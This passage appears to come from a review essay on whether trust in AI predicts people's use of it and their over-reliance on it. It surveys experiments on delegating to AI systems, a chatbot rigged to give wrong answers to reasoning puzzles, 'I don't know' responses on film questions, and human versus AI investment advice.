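Gillespie and colleagues think that trust fell because people who used generative AI came across its errors. If so, use can reduce trust as well as build it. The correlation of 0.48 could then overstate the effect of trust on use if people's experiences were mostly good, or understate it if they were mostly bad. The two surveys had different participants, as Gillespie and colleagues note, so the results cannot show whether the people who lost trust were the ones who had started using AI.

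### Choosing among AI systems of unknown quality

In an experiment, researchers can observe how much people use AI instead of relying on them to remember and report it, as surveys do. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave 330 people recruited online a series of decisions that they could make themselves or hand to an AI. The three tasks, each lasting ten rounds, were judging whether a skin image showed cancer, deciding whether to approve a loan, and judging whether a hotel review was genuine. Each right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence.

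In each round, participants saw a pool of ten AI systems. If they wanted help, they had to pick one and accept its answer without seeing it first. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. The researchers replaced the pool after each round so nobody could find a good system and stay with it. After each round, participants learned whether the answer had been right. They knew that the share of bad systems stayed the same, but not what it was.

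Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label. Every system labelled as less accurate was bad, but a third of the bad systems had the high-accuracy label. A final group, with nine bad systems, saw both accuracy and the quality of the data behind each system. Together, these identified the one good system with certainty.

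The study's design lets us calculate when delegating should improve accuracy. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. If three of the ten systems are bad, a participant who picks one at random will be right 67.5% of the time (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 15%), since good systems are right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. With accuracy labels, a sensible participant chooses among the eight systems with the better label, seven good and one bad, and is right about 81% of the time.

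| Bad systems in the pool | Expected accuracy of a random pick | Expected accuracy using the labels | Decisions delegated, with and without labels combined | Extra right answers per ten rounds from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Participants used AI less when more of the systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. With three bad systems, a typical participant would have done best by delegating every decision, even without labels, but participants delegated only 60% on average. With nine bad systems, they still delegated a third of their decisions, even though delegating would usually turn out badly. They learned little from thirty rounds of feedback. When Erlei and colleagues asked how many systems were bad, participants guessed too high when there were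 three and too low when there were six or nine.

Accuracy labels had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. With three bad systems in the pool, labels cut the odds of picking a bad one by about 90% and led to more than one extra right answer in every ten. With six or nine bad systems, labels cut those odds by a little over half. A researcher who measured only how often people delegated would have missed these benefits.

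In every round, the group with full information could have chosen a system that was right 90% of the time. They delegated 58% of their decisions and earned on average 147 fewer coins than if they had delegated everything, a difference of about five right answers out of thirty. The shortfall is large, though this group had only 30 participants, compared with 50 in each of the others.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. They did not measure trust, so they cannot tell these explanations apart. They did measure willingness to take risks, knowledge of AI and interest in technology. Only interest in technology predicted delegation, and people with more of it delegated less. The guesses about bad systems come closest to a measure of trust, since they reflect how competent people believed the available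 systems were. People expected too many bad systems when they delegated too little, and too few when they delegated too much. This pattern is consistent with beliefs about competence guiding use, but it comes from comparing whole groups, so it does not show that individuals who expected more bad systems delegated less.

General distrust of AI would not explain the whole pattern. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have started with similar attitudes. Yet one group did not use a nearly perfect system 42% of the time, while others kept delegating to very poor ones. People may have been slow to adjust to the quality of the system they were given, or they may have delegated the questions they found hard and answered the rest themselves.

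### Describing AI in different ways

Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, tried to change 280 Italian adults' trust in AI and measured their willingness to use it. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read about the history and development of AI, a second read about its technical characteristics and abilities, and a control group read a recipe for tiramisu.

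All participants then imagined using six AI systems, two each for healthcare, insurance and personal relationships. In each area, one system made a recommendation and the other generated something new, such as a diet plan. Participants rated their trust in each system and their willingness to comply with it from 1 to 7. Willingness to comply is the study's closest measure of adoption. They also rated how likely they were to recommend each system and how willing they would be to tell others they used it.

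The texts made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.20). Their effect on willingness to comply was marginal at best (p = 0.09), with averages of 4.51 after the technical text, 4.25 after the historical one and 4.30 after the recipe. Because the texts did not significantly change trust, the experiment could not test whether changing trust changes adoption. The result does suggest that reading a short text about AI in general does little to make people trust a particular system. The technical text was harder to understand than the others, which may have reduced its effect.

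The AI's purpose mattered much more. Participants rated insurance systems highest for both trust and willingness to comply, and relationship systems lowest. The two ratings rose and fell together across areas, which is consistent with trust leading to adoption. But someone who doesn't want a computer's help with his marriage will probably rate both low, without either causing the other. Guidi and colleagues also collected only ratings of imaginary systems, so they didn't measure actual adoption.

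### Quiz teams that could silence their AI

The participants in Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) had a stronger reason to decide carefully, because they were trying to win a tournament. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with the help of 16 AI agents. Before each round, every team picked two agents from a pool. The players knew the agents only by nickname and at first had no information about how good they were. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

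In one part of the game, an agent could buzz in and answer for its team without asking anyone. The team earned ten points for a right answer, but a wrong one shut it out of the question and could lose it five points. Between questions, a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game to stop it from buzzing. In one match, after the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent at once.

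Across 387 decisions about whether to let an agent play, the agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether the team muted it. Teams also muted agents more on topics where AI did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, according to an estimate of what would have happened without it. But 73% of the mutings came too late, often after the agent had already lost points. Another 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average, and 9% came at the best moment.

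The teams' choices of agents also roughly followed performance. In the in-person tournament, the order in which teams valued the agents correlated at 0.76 with the points the agents earned. In the online tournament, the correlation was 0.57, which was not significant with only eight agents.

In the other part of the game, the players agreed on a first answer, saw their two agents' suggestions, and then gave a final answer. Muted agents still made suggestions here, so a team could refuse to let an agent act alone and still take its advice. The players' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. They gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9%.

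These low error rates depend partly on Gor and colleagues' decision to count over-reliance only when the players had started out right. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or were unsure of theirs. They then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and the AI was wrong in roughly a quarter of these cases. A count of all the wrong answers players accepted would include these as over-reliance.

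Gor and colleagues describe muting and adoption as signs of trust, but both are forms of reliance, and the researchers did not ask players how much they trusted each agent. A researcher watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons players gave when they revised an answer. Players cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of decisions and their own knowledge in 35%. They cited an agent's reputation, which is probably the closest of these reasons to trust in a particular system, in 2%. Players may have acted on reputation without mentioning it, and they had already used it to choose their agents. Still, once they could see an answer, they seem to have judged the answer more than the agent that gave it.

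This suggests that trust may matter more when people decide whether to consult or delegate to an AI than when they decide whether to accept an answer they have already been given. The same distinction arises in reasoning tests where participants can choose whether to open a chatbot.

### Measuring trust before use

The quiz study followed the same teams over several rounds without recording trust ratings, and the global survey, which did record trust, measured each person only once. A longitudinal study measures people's trust in a system and then their later use of it, preferably from the system's logs, because people who like AI may remember using it more than they did.

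Such a study can help to show whether trust comes before use, which a single survey cannot. Researchers measure use both at the start and later, and ask whether early trust predicts later use among people who began with the same level of use. With standardized measures, the coefficient for early trust is:

(*a* − *b* × *c*) / (1 − *b*²)

Here *a* is the correlation between early trust and later use, *b* the correlation between early trust and early use, and *c* the correlation between early and later use. Suppose *b* is 0.48, as in the global survey, and *c* is 0.70 because most people keep their habits. If *a* were 0.34, the coefficient would be about zero. Trust would correlate with later use only because people who used AI a lot at the start still did so at the end. If *a* were 0.50, the coefficient would be 0.21, and trust would predict changes in use that early use did not.

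The clearest way to test whether trust predicts use is to measure trust before anyone has the system. If a hospital measured its doctors' trust in a diagnostic program a month before installing it, their answers could not be a result of using the program. The researchers could then see who started using it, who stopped, and whether the doctors who stopped had lost trust beforehand.

Even this would not prove that trust caused doctors to use the program. Doctors who are good with computers might trust it more at the start and also use it more later, and a doctor who moves to a busier ward might start using it for reasons unrelated to trust.

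## Reasoning problems with deliberately wrong AI answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments on reasoning problems, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials (one person answering one question). Participants could ignore the AI, and the experimenters knew which of its answers were wrong. Both conditions are necessary to find out whether trust matters more when people consult an AI or when they accept its answer.

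### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave gave participants seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each suggest an obvious but wrong answer. They reworded the problems because the originals are so well known. The best-known one asks for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The obvious answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, a study of how familiar people are with these puzzles, 68% of participants answered 10 cents and 28% answered 5.

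The chatbot was GPT-4o, which the researchers embedded in the survey next to each question. Participants could ask it anything or not use it at all. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong answer to the current problem, with a short explanation in both cases. It behaved normally on other subjects.

Shaw thinks it is essential to the method that people can choose whether to open a live chatbot and what to ask it. He told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that a study that simply presents an AI's answer is no substitute.

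### Consulting and following

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 participants, of whom 121 had no chatbot and 238 did.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, if consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Final answer right | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the questions and, when it was wrong, followed it about 80% of the time. They therefore adopted its error on 42% of the questions it was set to answer incorrectly (calculated from unrounded figures).

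Accuracy fell by much less than that, from 45.8% to 31.5%. The chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make on their own, and the group without a chatbot gave wrong answers more than half the time. Of the 42 errors that participants adopted per 100 questions, the chatbot probably caused only about 14, and the other 28 or so would have happened without it.

The chatbot gave right and wrong answers about equally often, and participants who used it averaged about 51% accuracy overall, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people responded the same way regardless of its error rate, a chatbot would raise their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But a chatbot could do much more harm if it made mistakes that nobody would make unaided and people still followed it.

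Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers, from 65% to 77%. Participants who happened to get more questions with wrong chatbot answers were not significantly less confident than the rest.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call the behavior they observed cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a specific task but stays in charge of the thinking, as with a calculator. Someone who asks a chatbot about the bat and the ball, then adds up the prices and sees that the total is wrong, has offloaded some of the work, while someone who enters 10 cents because the chatbot gave that answer has surrendered.

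The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave's theory adds AI as System 3, which can supply an answer before a person has done much thinking of either kind.

Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer in 73.2% of cases. They rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1%. Shaw and Nave classify the first outcome as surrender and the second as offloading.

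Participants' answers are not enough to justify these labels. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before participants saw the chatbot's, so they cannot distinguish someone who copied the chatbot from someone who worked hard on a puzzle, arrived at the tempting wrong answer and then found that the chatbot agreed. The 73.2% is a sound measure of over-reliance if every accepted wrong answer counts, but surrender in the strict sense is probably less common.

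### At which step trust matters

Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI with a three-item scale based on Jian and colleagues' 2000 questionnaire about automated systems. Participants completed it after the puzzles, along with a five-item scale for need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They then took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

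The table gives the results of Study 1 as odds ratios. The odds of consulting the chatbot, for example, are the chance that a person consults it divided by the chance that they don't. Each odds ratio is the number the odds are multiplied by when a person scores one standard deviation higher on the trait.

| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Following a wrong answer, if consulted | Answering correctly when the chatbot is wrong |
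|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.86 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.96 |

Trust predicted whether people consulted the chatbot and, more strongly, whether they followed its wrong answers. The coefficients behind these odds ratios are 0.50 (p = 0.007) and 1.25 (p < 0.001), respectively. People who enjoy thinking consulted the chatbot less, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at rejecting its errors. People with higher fluid intelligence consulted it almost as often as others but were much more likely to reject a wrong answer.

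This rough calculation combines the two steps, starting from a participant with average trust who consults the AI on 53% of questions and follows 80% of the wrong answers. The odds ratios imply the following for people whose trust is one standard deviation above or below average.

| | Low trust | Average trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consults the chatbot | 41% | 53% | 65% |
| Follows a wrong answer, if consulted | 54% | 80% | 93% |
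| Adopts the error, of all questions with a wrong answer | 22% | 42% | 61% |

A person with high trust would thus adopt nearly three times as many errors as a person with low trust. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the second step runs from 1.79 to 6.73. Low trust protects people only partly, since even the low-trust participant follows more than half of the wrong answers she asks for.

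The result held in Study 2, with 485 participants. On questions where people consulted the chatbot, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following its answer by about 2.5, counting right and wrong answers together. People who used the chatbot at least twice averaged 4.44 on the trust scale, compared with 3.45 for those who used it once or never. The significance test appears to treat each question as a separate person, which overstates the precision of this difference, but a gap of about one point among 485 people is unlikely to be chance. In the pooled data, trust multiplied the odds of surrendering rather than offloading by 4.36, while higher need for cognition and higher fluid intelligence each reduced those odds.

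These results don't show that trust affected whether people caught the chatbot's mistakes. The trust questions came after the puzzles, so participants who caught a mistake may have reported less trust as a result. It seems unlikely that trust was only a proxy for intelligence, with clever participants trusting AI less, because the correlations among the traits were all small, between −0.19 and 0.18. The trust scale also gives a single score, so it can't separate belief in the AI's competence from belief in its honesty.

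### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, half of the participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one randomly placed problem, which served as a baseline. On that problem, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

The time limit hardly changed how often people consulted the chatbot (49.9% of questions, against 53.9% without a limit). It did not make them follow wrong answers more often (72.3% of the time, against 74.6% without a limit). They followed right answers less often (67.4%, against 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time after asking. The link between trust and following the chatbot was about the same with and without the limit.

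Study 3 had 450 participants. Half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

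| Accuracy in Study 3 | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Average with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy in every column, but they raised it most on the question without a chatbot. Wrong chatbot answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points relative to working alone, compared with 12 in the control group. Over all questions, motivated participants gained nothing from the chatbot, which had a 50% error rate, because they had become good enough at the puzzles themselves. They still accepted most of its mistakes. These differences are approximate because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

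In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Payment and feedback brought an improvement here but did not achieve that. Shaw and Nave changed the two together, so the improvement might come from either one or the combination.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

A careful participant could check any answer to the puzzles by reasoning. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, instead chose questions that almost nobody could work out. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They expected such details to be largely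 missing from the text used to train language models. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also varied payment. Paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

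| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the AI, the share of right answers fell by more than half among unpaid participants. If participants had used it only where they would otherwise have declined to answer, that share would have stayed the same, so many must have given up an answer they would have got right. Confidence, which only Study 2 measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

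These participants consulted the AI far more often than Shaw and Nave's did, on about 90% of questions when unpaid. People can try to reason through a logic puzzle, but they have little besides the AI to turn to when they have forgotten a film. Having to ask for the advice also made little difference, as people declined about as rarely in Study 4, where it appeared automatically.

Payment helped a little. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes, it reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions and raised accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%. It did not help people without AI, presumably because money cannot help anyone remember details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on saying "I don't know", but they did not find this in any of the three experiments.

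In Study 3, the paid participants with AI still lost money. They answered 16% of questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly, which works out to a loss of 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust. They list it as one possible reason why people stopped saying "I don't know", along with the ease of repeating an answer already on the screen and the effect of fluent wording. The experiments are strong evidence that people over-rely on AI, but they cannot show whether people who trusted it more also over-relied on it more.

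### Paying people to work without the AI

A reward for correct answers pays the same whether people work out the answer themselves or copy it from an AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a bonus for thinking. In the study, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw an AI's answer and confidence level, then either accepted the answer or chose to classify the photograph themselves.

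There were three payment schemes, with 60 people in each. The standard scheme paid 6 pence for any right answer. The second paid 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if the person had chosen to solve the problem. The third also paid 3 pence, but its bonus for solving was 6 pence and applied only to photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Standard pay | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
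|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, even where the AI was better than people, so they also created under-reliance. The bonus on every photograph also encouraged people to click "solve" and then enter the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues treat this as gaming, and some participants admitted to it, but a person who honestly reached the AI's answer would look the same in the data.

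The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point overall and by about seven on the photographs where people tend to beat the AI. Holstein and colleagues report these gains as highly significant, but they seem to overstate the certainty. With 60 people in each group, the overall difference of 0.09 standard deviations should give a test statistic of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. Reliance fell so much that this problem hardly affects that result. The bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by photographs completed gives roughly 15 right answers in five minutes, compared with 16 under standard pay.

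Holstein and colleagues did not measure trust either, but all three groups saw the same AI, and a few pence changed the share of its answers that people accepted from half to an eighth. Anyone who used acceptance to measure trust would have concluded that one group trusted the AI four times as much as another.

### Whether it is unreasonable to follow a rigged chatbot

People who have found chatbots usually right have some reason to follow one without checking, and they cannot know that an experimenter has tampered with it. A traveller who goes to the wrong platform because a bribed station clerk lied has not reasoned badly either. On this view, the experiments show what happens to sensible people when a normally good source fails.

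Holstein and colleagues give a formal version of the argument. Checking takes effort, so a rational person who wants to maximize her gains will accept the AI's answer whenever

chance the AI is right ≥ chance she is right alone − cost of effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, and she would pay 3 cents to avoid the effort. The last term is 3/20, or 0.15. If she is right 80% of the time on her own, she should still accept advice from any AI that is right at least 65% of the time. She will make more mistakes if the AI is less accurate than she is, but the effort she saves is worth more to her than the money she loses.

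Marcoccia and colleagues believe their design answers the objection, because deferring to an AI that is nearly always wrong cannot be sensible delegation. But their participants did not know it was nearly always wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to stronger models, including GPT-5.5, the models got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often got the others right. A participant used to such models could reasonably have expected good answers. With equal rewards and penalties, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and paid participants with AI put their confidence at 74 out of 100. Answering therefore made sense given what they believed, and their mistake was to trust this AI on this kind of question.

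Shaw and Nave concede much of the point. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

The best reply comes from Shaw in the same call. The puzzles are simple, and participants could easily check whether the chatbot was right. Adding a 10-cent ball to a $1.10 bat takes a few seconds. A source's good record is a reason to accept claims that are hard to check, but only a weak reason to accept a sum that doesn't add up. The effort term in Holstein and colleagues' formula is also small when checking is this easy. This reply is convincing for the puzzles but not for the films, where participants had no quick way to test the answer.

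The feedback in Study 3 partly supports the reply. Participants learned immediately when an answer was wrong, so they had evidence that this particular chatbot was unreliable, yet they still followed 58% of its wrong answers. However, each person could use the chatbot on only six questions and consulted it on some of them, so a typical participant would have seen one or two wrong answers. That is very little evidence against an opinion formed over months of ordinary use, and repeated conversations would give people a better chance to learn.

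The objection does not change the finding that people with more trust accepted more wrong answers, but it does affect whether their trust was a mistake. In Study 2, participants with more trust tended to follow the chatbot's answers more often in general, so they would also have gained more when it was right. If a chatbot is wrong half the time, those gains may or may not outweigh the losses. If it is wrong on one puzzle in twenty, the people who trust it most would probably score highest, even though they would also accept the most wrong answers.

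## Investment and risk games in which people receive AI advice

In most experiments on financial advice, every participant receives a recommendation, and the researchers decide whether it comes from a person or an AI. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, could choose not to open the chatbot. The financial experiments therefore provide little evidence about who would consult an AI, but they measure well how much people change a decision after receiving its advice. They also use real money, so participants who follow the advice risk losing some, though usually not much.

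### Preferring a human adviser

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three experiments of this kind with more than 1,250 participants. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?") (Antipov, 2026) describes the results, which appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. The first two experiments are probably the ones on an earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), which had 138 and 578 participants.

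Before the game, participants said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI. In each round, they looked at an investment and decided how much to put in. They then saw a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could change the amount. Their decisions determined how much real money they won or lost. The first experiment on the poster lasted 32 rounds and the second 26.

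The average weight of advice was 0.43. At that weight, someone who first invested £40 and received advice to invest £80 would raise their investment to about £57.

Most participants preferred a human adviser, but in all three experiments AI advice influenced them about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that also examined trust, people who trusted AI less chose a human adviser more readily but were no less receptive to the AI's recommendations.

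This counts against trust as a predictor of reliance, because participants who distrusted the AI did not move less towards its advice. The measure of reliance was good, since participants committed to an amount before seeing the advice and had money at stake. The trust measure was also informative enough to predict which adviser participants preferred. However, questionnaires predict stated preferences more easily than behaviour, and a single experiment can miss a weak link for statistical reasons.

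Antipov, Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that hardly affect how they judge a particular piece of advice. For instance, someone who resents AI for taking work from illustrators has no special reason to think it gives bad advice about shares. Kappes sees the same split in public opinion. Worry about AI is growing in Britain and the United States while more people use it, and younger people use it more than older people despite viewing it more negatively.

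### Weak and strong preferences

The headline of Antipov's poster is about people who hate AI, but few of the participants seem to have felt so strongly. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human one), their average preference was 56.8, not far from indifference. Their preferences made little difference to how they used the advice, which is not very surprising given how mild those preferences were.

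In both experiments on the poster, people who strongly preferred human advisers gave more weight to human advice, and people who strongly preferred AI gave more weight to AI advice. A conference abstract with a very similar title and the same number of participants describes preference and the use of advice as "independent of each other", which is overstated given the exception for people with strong preferences. The results show that a mild preference for humans does not protect people from an AI's influence, but a strong aversion to AI may partly protect them.

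People's intention to take advice from each source was a better predictor than their preference between sources. A person who prefers a human adviser to an AI may still think well of both. During the game, participants had only one recommendation in front of them, so they had no need to compare advisers.

In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that people said they preferred forecasting advice that combined human and algorithmic sources, but their preferences did not affect how persuasive they found each source. People decided whether to revise a forecast based mainly on how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

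Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's investment advice was accurate or profitable, so their experiments measure reliance but cannot show over-reliance. If the advice was good, a sceptical participant who moved halfway towards it may have been right to do so.

### The choice to consult

Random assignment makes the comparison between human and AI advice fair, because if participants had chosen their own adviser, the AI group would have contained mostly people who liked AI. But random assignment also removes the choice of adviser, which trust did predict in this study.

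Suppose two investors each make ten decisions, and both give AI advice a weight of 0.43 when they see it. The first trusts AI and consults it on eight decisions, while the second distrusts it and consults it on two. Averaged over all ten decisions, the first investor moves 34% of the way towards what the AI would recommend, and the second moves 9%. If an experiment showed both investors the AI's advice every time, it would find no difference between them.

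Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found that people may readily follow an AI adviser's recommendations but still choose a human adviser. In three paid experiments with 1,176 participants, people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or from a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. When participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most picked the professional.

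Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. ChatGPT's advantage was smaller when participants could see how their investments were doing, because the results distracted them from the quality of the advice. Each source gave its own recommendations, so people may have followed ChatGPT's more because the advice was better or better explained, not because it came from an AI.

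Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54% had used AI to find investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. Some of the others may encounter AI advice anyway, since banks are adding AI assistants to their services. If Musso and Kappes's results apply outside the laboratory, customers who would not ask an AI for advice could be influenced by it about as much as those who would.

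Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) gave more than 1,100 online workers advice from an AI or from a group of people. Participants' beliefs about how well humans and AI perform at a task affected whether they heeded the advice. When they did heed it, they used AI and human advice in a similar way.

An average weight of advice can't separate these two steps. A weight of 0.43 could mean that everyone moved 43% of the way toward the advice, or that 43% of people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. But if low trust had led many people to ignore the AI, their average weight would also have been lower, and Musso and Kappes found no sign of this. Beliefs about an AI's ability at a specific task may affect reliance more than general trust in AI does, which would be consistent with both studies.

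### When people prefer to follow a human

Roberts, however, found that participants gave more weight to investment advice when they believed it came from a human. The study's 384 participants followed the same procedure of making a decision, receiving advice and then revising the decision. The weight they gave the AI's advice did not depend on whether the stakes were high or low, or on whether they were investing for themselves or for someone else.

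When Roberts split the results by the direction of the advice, the preference for a human adviser appeared only when the advice was to invest less than the participant had planned. Perhaps people take a warning more seriously from a person than from a program because a person could also lose money. Roberts had not predicted that the direction of the advice would matter, so this pattern needs a new experiment to confirm it.

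In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give customers investment advice produced either by AI alone or by a human and an AI together. According to Greubel and colleagues, the study shows that adding a human adviser can make customers more willing to follow AI-generated advice.

The strongest evidence against AI and human advice having equal influence comes from a meta-analysis summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*. People valued AI advice as highly as human advice in studies where they only had to judge it, but strongly preferred human advice in studies where they had to decide whether to follow it. For example, people rated AI-generated health plans as highly as human ones when they did not have to act on them, but they were more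 likely to adopt a plan that a human recommended because they perceived more empathy and trusted the source more.

This is hard to reconcile with Musso and Kappes's results, since their participants did have to act and still followed both sources equally. The topic may explain part of the difference, because empathy probably matters more in choosing a health plan than in choosing how much to invest. The stakes may also matter. In the meta-analysis, people were more receptive to AI when little depended on the decision, and participants in a psychology experiment can't lose much. But Roberts varied the stakes and found no such effect.

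Another possible reason is that investors can accept advice in part, while adopting a health plan is often a yes-or-no decision. Someone who is uneasy about AI may refuse the plan, but an investor can move from £40 to £57 without deciding that she trusts the source.

Researchers who ask people about AI advice can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much those people rely on it. In the meta-analysis, people relied on AI less than their ratings of the advice suggested, while in Musso and Kappes's experiments they relied on it more than their stated preferences suggested.

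### A trust game that affects a third party

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested what happens when AI advice conflicts with other information. Participants played a paid game in which they made decisions under uncertainty that affected both their own payoff and another person's. In a standard trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money to another, who can share the proceeds or keep them, so the first player does better by handing it over only if the second is likely to share.

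Participants who knew that their advice came from an AI often followed it even when it contradicted their own assessment and the information they had. This frequently cost them money and had undesirable effects on third parties. Klingbeil and colleagues conclude that merely knowing that an AI produced the advice caused over-reliance.

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust does not cover cases in which the vulnerable person is a third party rather than the person who trusts the AI. A loan officer may be willing to risk following a bad recommendation, but the harm may fall mostly on the applicant, who never agreed to that risk.

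Labeling advice as coming from an AI is different from changing how much someone trusts AI. People might follow the advice because they trust the AI, because they want to see what happens, or because they assume the researchers had a reason for including it. The effect of the label alone can't show which of these reasons explains their behavior.

In a later student study, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), people took advice about equally often whether it came from ChatGPT or from another participant. The study used a simplified online version of Klingbeil and colleagues' game with participants aged 18 to 65, and each source provided the advice in half of the trials.

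The study also added time limits to test whether mental strain changes how people use advice. But the limits applied only in the second block of trials, after participants had practised the game, so any effect of the limits would be mixed with the effect of practice. The comparison between AI and human advice does not have this problem, because both sources gave advice in each block. Its result suggests that the earlier finding may depend on details of the game or on which human source the AI is compared with.

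### An index fund that is always worse

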